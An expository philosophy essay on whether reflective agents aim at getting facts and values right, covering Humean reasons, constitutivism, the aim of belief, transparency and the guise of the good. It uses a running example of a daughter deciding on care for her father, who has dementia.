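# Does being a reflective agent involve an aim of getting facts and values right?

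## What it means to have an aim just by being an agent

People can step back from what they believe and want, and ask whether to go along with it. Some philosophers think that anyone who can do this already aims to answer correctly, both about how things are and about what matters. On their view the aim comes with being this kind of creature, much as trying for checkmate comes with playing chess. Others, following the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, reply that people care about getting things right only so far as it helps them get something else they want. The dispute belongs partly to metaethics, which studies what judgments about value and obligation are and whether anything makes them true, and partly to the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having it happen to you.

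Suppose Ana's father has dementia. He lives alone and wants to keep doing so, and Ana must decide whether to move him into a care home. She could make a mistake of fact about how he is coping. He may eat properly only on the days she visits, or the bad week that alarmed her may have come from an infection that has since cleared. She could also have every fact about his condition right and still misjudge how much his wish to stay should count. That would be a mistake of value, if people can make such mistakes, which some philosophers doubt.

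### Agents and their reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers usually mean the capacity to act intentionally, not the very loose sense in which acid acts on metal. A cat stalking a bird seems to qualify, although the encyclopedia's *Action* reports that Donald Davidson, one of the founders of the modern field, denied it. He thought that acting for a reason requires beliefs, and that having beliefs requires the concept of a belief.

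Ana, presumably unlike the cat, can notice that she wants the whole business over with and ask whether that is any reason to sign the forms. A reflective agent is a being that can step back from its beliefs and inclinations in this way, ask whether to go along with them, and act on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Harry Frankfurt drew a similar line in 1971, holding that among agents, only persons reflect on their motives and form desires about which desires should move them. A reflective agent needs only the capacity to step back, so Ana is still one while she brushes her teeth or snaps at her brother without thinking. The aim in dispute, the standing aim, is to respond correctly to matters of fact and of value. Its defenders ascribe it only to reflective agents.

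A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) takes the phrase "counts in favour of" from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Suppose Ana's father has left the gas on twice this month. That is a reason to move him, and also a reason to believe that he is unsafe alone. It seems to favour the action and the belief in the same way, which is partly why some hope that a single theory could cover both. Stronger reasons can outweigh either kind. Reasons that count in favour of something also differ from motives. If Ana moved her father because she wanted to sell his house, that would be the reason for which she acted, but it might not be a good one.

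People can take an interest in something as a means to something else (an instrumental interest) or for its own sake (a final interest). Ana's interest in the bus timetable is instrumental, since she wants to reach her father's house by noon and would stop caring about the timetable if she bought a car. Her interest in his welfare is presumably final. A person can also be interested in the same thing in both ways at once. Ana may want to know how her father is doing so that she can look after him, and she may also want not to be mistaken about him, whether or not the truth is useful.

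### The Humean view

Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley cannot stand it. There will be dancing at a party tonight, which is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away. Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, uses this example to introduce the idea that all reasons are like Ronnie's in that some psychological state of the person, on most versions a desire, explains them. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, set out the simplest model of this kind, on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve some desire of theirs. He called the model "sub-Humean" because Hume's own views were more complicated, and Schroeder thinks there is an excellent case that Hume did not hold a Humean theory.

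The label "Humean" has come to describe the view that an agent's reasons depend on its desires or ends, and that reason alone gives no grounds for criticizing ends that are coherent and informed. A Humean can tell Ana that she has misread her father's condition, or that a care home would frustrate what she wants for him. But suppose she has the facts right, her ends are coherent, and she gives his wish to stay no weight. The Humean may dislike her for it, but he cannot accuse her of an error in reasoning.

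Schroeder describes his own case for the Humean view as highly defeasible. It starts from the thought that Ronnie's reason to dance and anyone's reason not to murder are both reasons, so one might hope to explain them in the same way. He argues that we should look for this explanation in cases where reasons differ between people, because there we can see what makes the difference. Reasons that seem to hold for everybody are harder for the view to explain. If Katie needs help, that looks like a reason for anyone to help her, and it is hard to believe that everyone has a desire that would explain it. Some philosophers have kept the Humean view and given up part of ordinary morality instead. On Schroeder's reading, J. L. Mackie concluded that moral claims are all false. The main alternative to the Humean view ties reasons to ends worth pursuing, whether or not the agent wants them.

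### Two senses of "aim"

In the teleological sense, an aim is a goal that an agent, or some system within the agent, actually pursues, as when an archer aims at a target. "Aim" can also be used in a normative sense, to mean a standard by which something counts as correct or incorrect whether or not anyone tries to meet it. For example, a quiz contestant who says anything just to get off the stage can still give a wrong answer.

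This ambiguity arises whenever philosophers say that belief aims at truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* describes the aim as "some sort of commitment or teleological directedness", which leaves both senses open. Ralph Wedgwood uses the normative sense. He remarks that beliefs "are not little archers" and takes the claim that they aim at truth to mean that a belief is correct if and only if what the person believes is true.

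Ana's belief may aim at truth in one sense but not the other. Suppose that, without quite admitting it, she wants to feel justified in moving her father, so she dwells on his bad days and explains away the good ones. Then she may not be pursuing the truth about how he is coping, and the teleological claim about her looks doubtful. Her belief that he cannot manage is still incorrect if he can. This standard applies even if she doesn't care about it, so pointing to it does not by itself explain why she should care.

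### Chess, and what it would be for action to have an aim

A constitutive aim is one that something must have to be the kind of thing it is. In the standard example, someone who moves chess pieces according to the rules but doesn't try to checkmate the other player, or even to draw, is not playing chess. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, defines a constitutive aim with two conditions. Every instance of the activity must have the aim, and having the aim must be part of what makes something an instance of the activity. The second condition excludes aims that all participants merely happen to share. Even if every chess player also hoped to enjoy the game, enjoyment would not be a constitutive aim of chess, because someone could play without that hope.

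Chess players can have aims besides checkmate. A parent teaching a child may see a mate in two moves and pass it up to keep the game going. A parent who is trying to lose is a harder case, because they still seem to be playing chess. Katsafanas answers that this parent is playing a variant, or a more complicated version, in which a further aim overrides the usual one, and that calling it simply "chess" leaves out something important, as calling a job interview "talking" would. This answer is reasonable for a game with a rule book. It would be less convincing for an activity whose nature is disputed, because someone defending the claim that the activity has a particular aim could reclassify every apparent counterexample as a variant.

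Katsafanas derives reasons from the aim of checkmate using a principle he calls Success: if someone aims at a goal, the goal is a standard of success for them and gives them reasons. A chess player has a reason to move the rook if the move brings checkmate closer. Constitutivism applies the same pattern much more widely. It is the view that norms for agents follow from what it is to be an agent, to act or to believe. If action itself had a constitutive aim, Success would imply that everyone who acts has certain reasons, whatever else they want. Both sides of the dispute over Katie could accept this, since reasons would depend on the agent's aims, as Humeans say, and some of them would still be universal.

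Action has no single obvious goal, as chess does. Katsafanas himself lists walking to a shop, robbing a shop, taking a nap and listening to a concert, and asks why anyone should think these share an aim. Several philosophers have proposed a shared aim, including David Velleman, who suggests it is understanding what one is doing. Kieran Setiya denies that all actions share an aim, and holds that each aims only at its own particular end. Part of the difficulty is that a goal like "doing the right thing" may be too formal to guide anyone, while it is easy to imagine an agent who lacks a substantive one like Velleman's.

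Games also differ from agency in that people can stop playing. Tubert (2010), in *Constitutive Arguments*, points out that nobody commits handball by picking up the ball after the match to take it home. The rules of soccer bind players, and a person who does not care to play can ignore them. Constitutivists reply that no one can opt out of being an agent in the same way, although critics have asked why a person could not be something very like an agent instead. A player who handles the ball during the match, however, has broken a rule and is still playing. She would be outside the game if the rules played no part in her thinking. Similarly, a person can have an aim and often fail to achieve it, so Ana's mistakes about her father would not be evidence that she was not trying to get him right.

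### Singh on whose aim it is

In *What's in an Aim?*, Keshav Singh is sympathetic to constitutivism but thinks its best-known defenders rely on the wrong sense of "aim". Velleman and Katsafanas both treat a constitutive aim as a goal that regulates what the agent does. Singh first objects that reaching a goal is success only in a descriptive sense. If every agent had the goal, that would explain why the standard applies to all of them, but not why it has authority over any of them. The Success principle fills this gap by assuming that goals give reasons, which is already a claim about what people have reason to do. This is a strong objection to constitutivism as a foundation for all norms, but it does less damage to the claim that reflective agents have a standing aim of getting facts and values right. They might all pursue correct answers even if it remained an open question what, if anything,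 that gives them reason to do.

He also argues that goals fit attitudes badly, adapting a dilemma that Nishi Shah posed about belief. Suppose that a fear is correct if and only if its object is dangerous. When people ask themselves whether to be afraid of something, only signs of danger seem relevant. Suppose also that fear aims at danger because some disposition steers our fears towards dangerous things. A disposition strong enough to explain why only danger counts when we deliberate would rule out fears that arise from other causes, which are common. A weaker disposition would allow those fears but could not explain why only danger counts.

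Singh's remaining objection is that only people have goals. Beliefs and actions don't, so on the teleological reading, "belief aims at truth" is a claim about believers. Constitutivism then begins to look like the view that reasons come from the agent's motives, with the added stipulation that everyone shares some of those motives. Singh finds this disappointing, but it is much less so for someone asking about the aims of agents rather than the aims of their beliefs.

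Singh proposes commitment instead. On his account, to believe something is to represent it as true in a way that commits you to its truth. In making that commitment, you make truth the standard for what you accept by an act of will, somewhat as you create an obligation by promising. Singh borrows the model from Ruth Chang, who holds that people can give something the force of a reason by an act of will. Singh adds that the commitment begins as soon as a person faces the question. So once Ana seriously asks whether her father is coping, she is committed to answering yes if and only if he is, whatever answer she hopes for.

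Singh can thus attribute to a reflective agent something close to a standing aim about facts without claiming that she has a hidden goal. But he has to posit a power to bring norms into existence by willing them, which he calls conjuration and defends by how much it would explain. A reader who doubts that this power exists will think his view has the same gap he found in the goal-based view. He also says less about action, where he takes the relevant property to be that an action makes sense to the agent and to others. Moving her father and leaving him at home could both make perfectly good sense to Ana, and Singh does not try to derive particular norms from this property.

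### Four claims in one

The thesis that every reflective agent has the standing aim of getting facts and values right combines four claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

1. The fact claim: the aim covers matters of fact. When Ana asks how her father is coping, she aims at the true answer.
2. The value claim: the aim covers matters of value. When she asks how much his wish to stay should count, she aims to give it the weight it really has.
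3. The non-instrumental claim: the aim is not merely a means. Ana's interest in answering correctly does not come down to its usefulness for something else she wants, such as her father's safety or a quiet conscience.
4. The universal claim: every reflective agent has the aim. Ana has it because she can ask these questions at all, and so does her brother, who would like the house sold.

A philosopher might accept the fact claim without the value claim. Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, argues that constitutivism can fit one domain well and another awkwardly, so an argument that works for belief cannot simply carry over to morality. The meaning of the value claim also depends on one's view of value. For a value realist, who thinks that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes, Ana is trying to give her father's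 wish the weight it already has. A Humean can accept a milder version, on which she is trying to work out what her own ends would call for if they were coherent and informed.

Most Humeans will agree that Ana wants the truth about her father's condition, but they will say she wants it because she wants him safe, and so they reject the non-instrumental claim. They could also allow that every agent wants some truths, since anyone with ends needs to know a little about how to reach them. Or they could grant that Ana cares about the truth for its own sake but attribute this to her character, denying only the universal claim.

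The brother is the harder case for a defender of the standing aim. He can reflect as well as Ana can, but we can suppose that he has no interest in how their father is coping or what their father's wishes deserve, except as obstacles to a sale. The thesis still applies to him on the normative reading, because his judgments can be incorrect whether he minds or not. But the teleological reading implies that he is in fact trying to get these things right, so its defender has to find that aim somewhere in him, perhaps in the care he takes over his calculations about the sale, and then explain why it should extend to questions he would rather not ask.

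## Belief and the aim of truth

Defenders of the fact claim usually start from the nature of belief. If beliefs by nature aim at truth, and reflective agents have beliefs, then perhaps reflective agents aim at truth too. Both parts of this argument can be questioned. Engel (2005) remarks in *Truth and the Aim of Belief* that philosophers sometimes present "belief aims at truth" as a truism and sometimes as a discovery about the essence of belief. Even if a belief has an aim, the person who holds it may not share that aim.

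### What Williams meant

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "beliefs aim at truth" in a 1973 essay on whether people can decide what to believe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used it to cover three observations: we assess beliefs as true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and saying "I believe he's eating" is a qualified way of saying that he is eating. *Believing Against the Evidence* points out that Williams offered the slogan only as a rough summary. None of the observations mentions a goal, and a Humean could accept them all.

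Williams used the idea that belief aims at truth to argue that nobody can believe at will. Ana might sleep better if she believed that her father had a proper lunch today. She can picture him eating it whenever she likes, and she can assume that he ate it while she works out how much supper to bring. But if she could acquire the belief just by deciding to, she could acquire it whether or not she thought it was true. Knowing that, she could hardly regard it as a belief about what happened at lunch.

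The way people talk also suggests that a false belief has something wrong with it, while a false assumption need not. "I'm assuming he had lunch, but he didn't" is a normal remark from someone doing a calculation. "I know he had lunch, but he didn't" is a contradiction, because knowledge can't be false. "I believe he had lunch, but he didn't" is a very odd thing to say about oneself, though it isn't a contradiction, since people do have false beliefs.

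Many philosophers since Williams have tried to explain facts like these by a single feature that distinguishes beliefs from other attitudes, and they have kept his phrase for it. They disagree about whether the aim is truth or something more demanding, such as knowledge. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* also lists understanding, epistemic virtue and justification as candidates. This disagreement matters less to the fact claim than what it means to have the aim.

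### Accepting something in order to get it right

Velleman's *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996) begins with the difference between believing and wanting. If Ana wants her father's door to be locked, she treats that as something to bring about, whereas if she believes it is locked, she treats that as already true. But people who assume or imagine something also treat it as true, in a sense. Velleman calls the attitude shared by believing, assuming and imagining "acceptance", and asks what distinguishes belief from the other kinds.

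Velleman distinguishes believing, assuming and imagining by the purpose for which a person accepts something. People assume things to set up a possibility for argument or inquiry, and they imagine things to stimulate their desires or satisfy them vicariously. To believe something is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. Velleman uses an example from Williams, in which two men imagine assassinating the Prime Minister and both picture Lord Salisbury as the victim. One wrongly thinks that Salisbury is Prime Minister. The other knows that he isn't, and has cast him in the part. The two men could have the same images in mind. On Velleman's account, both accept that Salisbury is Prime Minister, but the first does so to identify the Prime Minister correctly and the second does so for his own entertainment.

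Velleman insists that the aim need not be the person's own. An acceptance can aim at truth because the mechanisms that produce and revise it have the function of tracking the truth. When Ana walks into her father's kitchen and sees that the gas is on, she believes it at once, without setting herself a goal, so if her belief has an aim, that aim belongs to the mechanisms of her perception.

Some critics doubt that we need an aim to tell beliefs from assumptions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several of them point instead to the role of belief in motivating people. Velleman, writing later with Nishi Shah, replied that an assumption also disposes people to behave as if it were true. They are right, but Ana's assumption about lunch affects what she does only while she is planning supper, whereas her belief about the gas would affect almost anything she did in that kitchen.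 A theory that described this difference precisely might not need an aim.

### Shah's transparency argument

A neighbour tells Ana that her father was out in the street at two in the morning, and she wonders whether to believe it. Almost immediately she is asking whether he was there, and so how well the neighbour could see and whether there is mud on her father's shoes. The question whether to believe something gives way to the question whether it is so, and the answer to the second settles the first. Shah calls this transparency. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, note that it does not happen with supposing or imagining. Ana could establish that her father stayed in bed and still wonder whether to suppose, for planning purposes, that he had gone out.

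The question here is what to believe, which differs from what one already believes. If Ana wants to know whether she already thinks her father is unsafe, she should ask herself whether he is unsafe and notice her first answer. Careful reasoning might change the state of mind she is trying to detect.

In 2003 Shah argued that Velleman's account could not explain transparency, using a dilemma that Singh later adapted for fear. If truth-tracking mechanisms must fully control every belief, then wishful thinking never produces beliefs, but it plainly does. If the mechanisms need only have some influence, it is unclear why Ana cannot weigh the comfort of disbelieving her neighbour alongside the mud on the shoes.

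*Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), a set of course notes on Shah's work, considers several responses to this problem. One is to treat wishful beliefs as malfunctions of mechanisms whose job is to track the truth. The notes find it implausible that every such case is a malfunction, although a mechanism can surely have a job and often do it badly. Another response is that truth-tracking mechanisms have complete control during deliberation and partial control at other times. This looks contrived, and wishes can influence people even while they deliberate, though people cannot openly count a wish as a reason for the belief. Shah held that even complete control would not explain transparency, and he seems to be right about this, because a description of what causes Ana's beliefs does not explain why she regards only certain considerations as relevant.

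Shah and Velleman therefore kept part of the old account, that truth-tracking mechanisms must have some influence on a belief, and added that the concept of belief includes a standard: a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Velleman had thought that this standard followed from the aim, but he gave that up after Shah objected that how an attitude ought to turn out need not follow from how it is in fact controlled. They use this standard to explain transparency, roughly as follows.

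1. In asking whether to believe that her father was in the street, Ana uses the concept of belief.
2. That concept includes the standard that such a belief is correct if and only if he was in the street.
3. She cannot apply this standard to a belief while trying to make the belief meet some competing standard instead.
4. So her only way to settle whether to believe it is to settle whether he was there.

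This allows for wishful thinking, because a wish can produce a belief in someone who never asks whether to believe anything. It also allows toddlers and animals to have beliefs even though they lack the concept of belief. Shah and Velleman object that if believing meant accepting truth as a norm for one's attitude, toddlers and animals could not believe anything. Singh's account of belief as commitment seems open to the same objection.

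They also discuss apparent counterexamples in which people seem to believe for practical reasons. Pascal argued that it is in a person's interest to believe in God. Someone who accepts his argument may take steps to acquire the belief, but accepting it does not by itself make her a believer. Practical considerations can, however, properly affect when a person stops checking. Someone who adds up a long column of figures may suspect that the sum is 1,234 but hold off believing it until she has added them again. How much checking makes sense depends on the stakes, so a person has reason to believe quickly that there is a predator in the shadows, and reason to be slow to believe that she has proved a famous conjecture. Ana might likewise keep treating "he can't manage" as a hypothesis for another week, because a move would be hard to reverse.

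The course notes use a chess example to show a gap in this explanation. A player wondering whether to move her bishop to a certain square does not settle the question by finding that the move would be correct, because other moves may be correct too. To close the gap, the notes suggest that exactly one of believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment is correct at any time, and that a person cannot avoid all three. But Ana's father either was in the street or wasn't, so if truth alone determines which attitude is correct, suspending judgment would never be correct, even for someone with no evidence. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, reject the whole approach and argue that a norm of truth explains neither transparency nor our inability to believe at will.

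Transparency may well be real even if nobody has yet explained it. When people make up their minds about a matter of fact, they seem to treat only signs of truth as relevant. This is evidence for the fact claim whichever theory of belief is right.

### Côté-Bouchard on the authority of epistemic norms

Both readings of the aim have to fit ordinary beliefs. *The Similarity Hypothesis in Metaethics* observes that only a small subset of our beliefs, roughly those that result from conscious deliberation, seem to come with any intention to get at the truth. Perceptual beliefs don't, and wishful ones often seem to arise from a different motive. The normative reading can accommodate both kinds, but someone who adopts it still has to explain why anyone has a reason to avoid a belief because it is incorrect.

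The philosopher Charles Côté-Bouchard argued in 2016 that the aim of belief, on any reading, cannot give people a reason to follow epistemic norms such as "believe only what your evidence supports". Many norms apply to people without giving them any reason to comply. He borrows an example from Richard Joyce, in which soldiers drag a man named Celadus off the street and force him to fight as a gladiator. The rules of the arena forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, but doing so is Celadus's only hope of survival. The rule applies to him, but it doesn't seem to give him any reason to obey it. Côté-Bouchard asks whether the aim of belief could make epistemic norms any different.

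Suppose first that truth is the function of belief, as filtering blood is the function of the liver. People have good reason to want a working liver because they want to stay alive and well, and the fact that livers have a function adds nothing to that reason. Contract killing has a purpose too, but taking it up gives nobody a good reason to kill efficiently. A defender might answer that true beliefs, unlike murders, are valuable. Côté-Bouchard replies that the authority of the norms of belief then comes from the value of true belief, and the aim plays no part. The fact that agents can't avoid having beliefs doesn't help either, just as an alcoholic's inability to stop drinking doesn't justify the drinking. An agent also needs only some beliefs that work properly, and can get by with many that don't.

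If the aim belonged to the believer, it might give her reasons, as other goals are often thought to. Côté-Bouchard argues that believers often lack the aim. A football fan who has recorded last night's match wants to avoid the score, but sees it in a newspaper. A radio listener with no interest in obscure historical facts hears that a Londoner named John was born on 6 February 1626, and believes it. A sick man who cannot bear to think of dying becomes convinced that he will recover. None of them wanted or intended to believe the truth about the matter. Perhaps they all have a general desire for true beliefs, but Côté-Bouchard thinks that some people want the truth only about things that matter to them, or only when knowing it would not be disastrous.

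In discussing the normative reading, Côté-Bouchard compares belief with sudoku, where writing the same number twice in a column is incorrect but a person may have no reason at all to avoid it. If "correct", applied to beliefs, already means "what there is good reason to believe", then the thesis merely restates the authority it was supposed to explain. Côté-Bouchard leaves open whether epistemic norms have authority. They might get it from the value of true belief, have it as a brute fact, or turn out to be like the rules of etiquette.

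His case against deriving authority from function or from correctness is convincing, but someone could accept it and still think that all reflective agents have the standing aim. The examples of the football fan, the listener and the sick man matter more here because they bear on whether people have the aim at all. None of the three, however, was asking a question. The fan learned the score by accident. If he had opened the newspaper to find out who won, it would be natural to say that he was trying to get the true answer. So the examples refute the claim that people aim at truth whenever they form a belief, but people may still aim at it whenever they try to make up their minds.

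### From beliefs to believers

A passing remark by Shah and Velleman supports this narrower claim. A belief is a state, but a judgment is an act in which a person affirms something to herself, and they hold that this act has a literal aim. To judge that something is so, she must be trying to affirm it only if it is true. Otherwise she is telling a story or making a conjecture. When Ana makes up her mind whether her father is coping, she herself, and not only her perception or memory, is aiming at the true answer. Any reflective agent can ask such questions, so it will have this aim whenever it tries to answer one.

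That is still some way from a standing aim, because a person can leave a question alone. Velleman says that whether to be inclined toward the truth on a given topic is "left entirely open". He compares reasons for belief with reasons to sacrifice a pawn, which apply to chess players of every temperament but not to people who aren't playing. If Ana's brother has never considered how their father is coping, he has no beliefs about it to criticize. The standard of correctness forbids false beliefs but only permits true ones, so nobody violates it by failing to believe every truth. The brother may well have a duty to find out how his father is, but it would come from what he owes his father, not from the nature of belief.

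People can also form beliefs while caring about something other than their truth. Velleman distinguishes being indifferent to the truth of what one accepts, which makes the acceptance a fantasy or an assumption, from being indifferent to the truth of one's beliefs, which one can be while still having them. Suppose Ana wants to believe her father is fine, so she phones only the cousin who always says he is. Her plan depends on her tendency to believe what the evidence in front of her suggests. Her belief aims at truth in Velleman's sense, but her aim in arranging to have it is comfort. So the fact that beliefs aim at truth does not show that believers also aim at it.

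People can aim to judge truly without caring about truth for its own sake. A quiz contestant tries to give the true answer but may want it only for the prize money. Epistemic instrumentalists think that reasons for belief hold because believing well serves someone's ends. They can agree that everyone who makes a judgment is trying to judge truly.

Trying to find something out may be a different activity from forming a belief. Buckareff (2023), in *The Constitutive Aim of Inquiry*, describes a historian who wants to know how far one suspect was responsible for the 1886 Haymarket Square bombing in Chicago. She spends a day in an archive looking for documents about where the police were standing. The day can be a success even if it leaves her main question unanswered. Buckareff proposes that inquiry aims at understanding and that the norms of inquiry may come from this aim. If he is right, we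 can't infer what inquirers aim at from what beliefs aim at, and a defender of the standing aim needs a separate account of inquiry. On his account, too, the aim belongs to people who are inquiring, so it doesn't apply to Ana's brother, who isn't inquiring.

### Grounding the norms in agency

In *Epistemic Schmagency?*, Flowerree agrees that the nature of belief cannot give epistemic norms their authority, and looks for the source of that authority in the nature of agency. The title refers to David Enoch's objection to constitutivism about action. Enoch imagines a "schmagent", who is almost an agent but lacks the aim that agents must have, and who asks why he should be an agent instead. Flowerree thinks the same question is harder to dismiss when it is about belief.

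A good belief is a true one, but that does not yet give anyone a reason to have good beliefs. Similarly, a good knife is sharp, but that is no criticism of someone who keeps a blunt one for butter or uses a knife to tap out a rhythm. Flowerree argues that talking about believers instead of beliefs does not solve the problem, because a person can still ask why she should be a good believer. Alex, for example, reads psychological research suggesting that people who overrate themselves and their prospects are happier and more successful, and decides to cultivate the same bias. She would rather be a "schmeliever", who manages her beliefs by that policy. Her decision may be unwise, but it makes sense. Telling her that she is bound to have beliefs anyway does not give her a reason to be a good believer. Sam, who has clinical paranoia, may be unable to stop having paranoid thoughts, but he has no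 reason to try to meet the standard that makes some of them better examples of paranoia than others.

Flowerree proposes that believing is part of acting. An agent sets goals and pursues them. To set the goal of changing something, it must represent how things are now, and that representation is correct only if it is accurate. To pursue the goal, it also needs beliefs about what would achieve it, and because agents exist over time, it must keep those beliefs up to date. Flowerree adds Christine Korsgaard's idea that a full description of an action includes the agent's reasons for it, and so includes what the agent took to be true. On this view, beliefs are part of an action, as paint is part of a painting, and not merely a help to it, as a good breakfast is to taking an exam. If someone asks why they should have beliefs, Flowerree can answer that they are an agent and that agency requires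 belief.

This view supports the fact claim better, because it makes getting the facts right a concern of the agent and explains why no agent could lack that concern completely. But Flowerree presents it as a sketch, and it does not show that agents must believe well. An action is intelligible because of what the agent took to be true, which need not be true or even reasonable. If Ana moves her father because she has talked herself into thinking that he can't cope, her action makes sense once we know what she believed. Alex's inflated view of her talents would also make her applications for difficult jobs intelligible. Flowerree says that believing well is part of acting well, but comparing beliefs to the paint in a painting supports only the weaker claim that believing is part of acting.

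The parts of the sketch about finding effective means and keeping beliefs up to date do favour accuracy. They are plausible, but they seem to work because an agent with badly mistaken beliefs tends not to get what it wants. That is close to the instrumental defence of epistemic norms that Flowerree rejects because false beliefs like Alex's sometimes serve people better. It also limits the aim to what matters for the agent's projects. The brother needs to be right about what the house is worth and whether he can legally sell it, and he may also need to know whether their father could manage elsewhere, if the sale depends on it. But if his plans never depend on whether their father is lonely, nothing in this account of agency gives him the aim of finding out.

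## Desire, choice and the aim of the good

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates claims that every soul pursues the good and does whatever it does for the sake of it. Medieval philosophers similarly claimed that people desire things under the guise of the good. "The guise of the good" now names the thesis that anyone who desires something, or acts intentionally, sees what they desire or do as good in some way. If desire and action aim at the good roughly as belief aims at truth, that might support the value claim, that reflective agents aim to get matters of value right.

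"Good" has a very broad sense here. Suppose Ana stays in bed on the morning she promised to visit her father. She may think she is behaving badly, but she still fits the thesis if she sees some good in staying, such as the warmth of the bed. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, also accepts the formulation that the agent must see her action as supported to some extent by her reasons. This breadth makes the thesis easier to accept. It also means that the thesis could be true of someone who never tries to work out what is best.

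### Desire or action, judgment or appearance

Sergio Tenenbaum, a leading defender of the guise of the good, defines it as the claim that people always aim at the good when they desire something, or perhaps when they intend it or do it intentionally. Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, quotes this definition and separates the claim about desire from the claim about intention. Suppose Ana feels an urge to scream when her father asks the same question for the tenth time. If the thesis covers every desire, she sees something good in screaming even if she would never do it. If it covers only intentional action, it doesn't apply to her urge unless she acts on it. Some recent defenders argue only for the claim about action. One of them, Joseph Raz, starts *On The Guise of the Good* from the idea that intentional actions are those people perform for reasons, as they see those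 reasons.

Defenders also disagree about what it is to see something as good. Raz and Davidson think it involves a belief or judgment, while Tenenbaum thinks a desire is more like an appearance. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. In the same way, screaming might look good to Ana when she is tired and exasperated, even though she judges that there is nothing to be said for it. On Tenenbaum's view, then, a desire she disowns is not a counterexample to the claim that we see what we desire as good.

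Paul Boswell (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2018) draws a related distinction. On what he calls the assertoric model, goodness is part of what the agent represents, so if Ana wants a cup of tea, she believes, or seems to perceive, that it would be good. On the attitudinal model, which he associates with Tenenbaum, she represents only the cup of tea, and wanting it is itself a way of representing it as good. Belief seems to work as the attitudinal model describes. A person who believes that it is raining regards this as true without needing the further thought that it is true that it is raining. If she needed that thought, she would presumably have to regard it as true as well, and so on without end. Critics also object that the assertoric model requires toddlers to have a concept of the good before they can want anything. Boswell still prefers the assertoric model, because he thinks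 that what a person represents about an action is what makes it intelligible to her.

On either model, people must be guided by the good through some awareness of it. Boswell points out that someone would not satisfy the thesis if her dispositions steered her towards good things without her having any idea that they were good. Velleman required less for belief, allowing the aim to belong to mechanisms that the believer knows nothing about.

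### Making sense of what people do

The best-known argument for the guise of the good is that we cannot make sense of an action unless we know what the agent saw as good about it. Elizabeth Anscombe, who revived the thesis in the 1950s, imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. She thought we could not understand him until we heard what was desirable about having one.

Boswell describes a real case in which a man called Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when it occurred to him that he should kneel in front of an approaching car. He did, and the car stopped just short of him. When the driver demanded to know what he was doing, Dave had no idea, and some twenty-five years later he still had none. Boswell concludes that Dave had no reason of his own for kneeling. Defenders of the guise of the good can add that he had no reason because he saw nothing good in kneeling.

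But Dave also recalled that kneeling had seemed to make perfect sense and to be what he should do. That fits an objection from Kieran Setiya. If a woman is drinking coffee because she loves Sophocles, we are no less puzzled when we learn that she considers this a good reason. Boswell answers that an action is intelligible to an agent only if it appears good to her in some more specific way. Dave felt that he should kneel, but he didn't see kneeling as brave, exciting or good in any other specific way. Kirwin suggests that the coffee drinker would at least make sense to herself if she could explain the connection, for example by saying that the winner of a coffee-drinking competition chooses which Greek tragedian gets a statue.

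### Perversity and despair

Many of the modern doubts go back to Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979). Stocker argued that whether people want what they see as good depends on their mood and energy. Someone in despair may see clearly what good she could do and have no wish to do it, while someone full of hatred may want to do harm because it is harm. Only the hatred conflicts with the guise of the good, because that thesis does not imply that people want everything they see as good. Despair is still a problem for the standing aim. If Ana became so worn down that her father's welfare looked as important as ever but no longer moved her, it would be hard to say that she was aiming at it.

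Velleman's "The Guise of the Good" (1992) discusses Milton's Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good." Anscombe had argued that even Satan must see something good about evil, perhaps his freedom in refusing to submit. Velleman replied that this would make him "a rather sappy Satan", who still loves the good and merely disagrees with God about what is good. Velleman wanted a theory of agency to allow for someone who rejects the good altogether. Holmen (2015), in *Action and the problem of evil*, agrees that nothing in human agency rules out diabolic evil.

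Velleman accepted that people who act for reasons must care about doing what makes sense. He thought that for someone in despair, doing what is bad may make sense. Kirwin counts this view as close enough to the guise of the good for her purposes. It gives much less support to the claim that reflective agents aim to get values right, because a person can suit her actions to her mood without trying to find out what is valuable.

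Setiya rejects even this weaker requirement. He holds that people can act for a reason without thinking that it supports what they are doing. In one of his examples, a smoker who is quitting at midnight smokes a whole packet because he won't be able to smoke tomorrow. He doesn't enjoy it, and he knows that quitting does nothing to justify it. In another, a man runs out of his burning house while his family is still inside. His reason for running is the danger, though he admits that it is no reason to leave them. Kirwin adds a case from Gary Watson, of a man who thinks that sexual desire is the devil's work and acts on it anyway. He doesn't see the pleasure as counting in favour of acting on the desire, since he thinks that enjoying the devil's work makes it worse.

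A defender can answer that these people must see some good in what they do, whatever they say. The man running from the fire is probably glad to be safe. Kirwin is sympathetic to the guise of the good, but she thinks we should be willing to take such people at their word. Someone with ordinary inconsistent beliefs will affirm each of them if asked separately, whereas the smoker would sincerely deny that there was anything good about his smoking. Some part of him might see good in it, but that doesn't mean that he does, just as having a blue part doesn't make a ship blue.

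### Silverstein's lunch

Matthew Silverstein argues against a stronger thesis, that asking what to do is the same as asking what one ought to do. Gibbard accepts this thesis for an "ought" that takes everything into account. Gibbard thinks that if someone said he had worked out both what he ought to do and what to do, we would need some ingenuity to see the distinction.

In *Ethics and Practical Reasoning*, Silverstein gives an example in which he knows that he ought to have lunch at home tomorrow. He overeats in restaurants, money is tight, and his refrigerator has the ingredients for one of his favourite sandwiches. Yet he hasn't decided where to eat, or even thought about it, and he sees no point in doing so until tomorrow. So he has settled what he ought to do without settling what to do.

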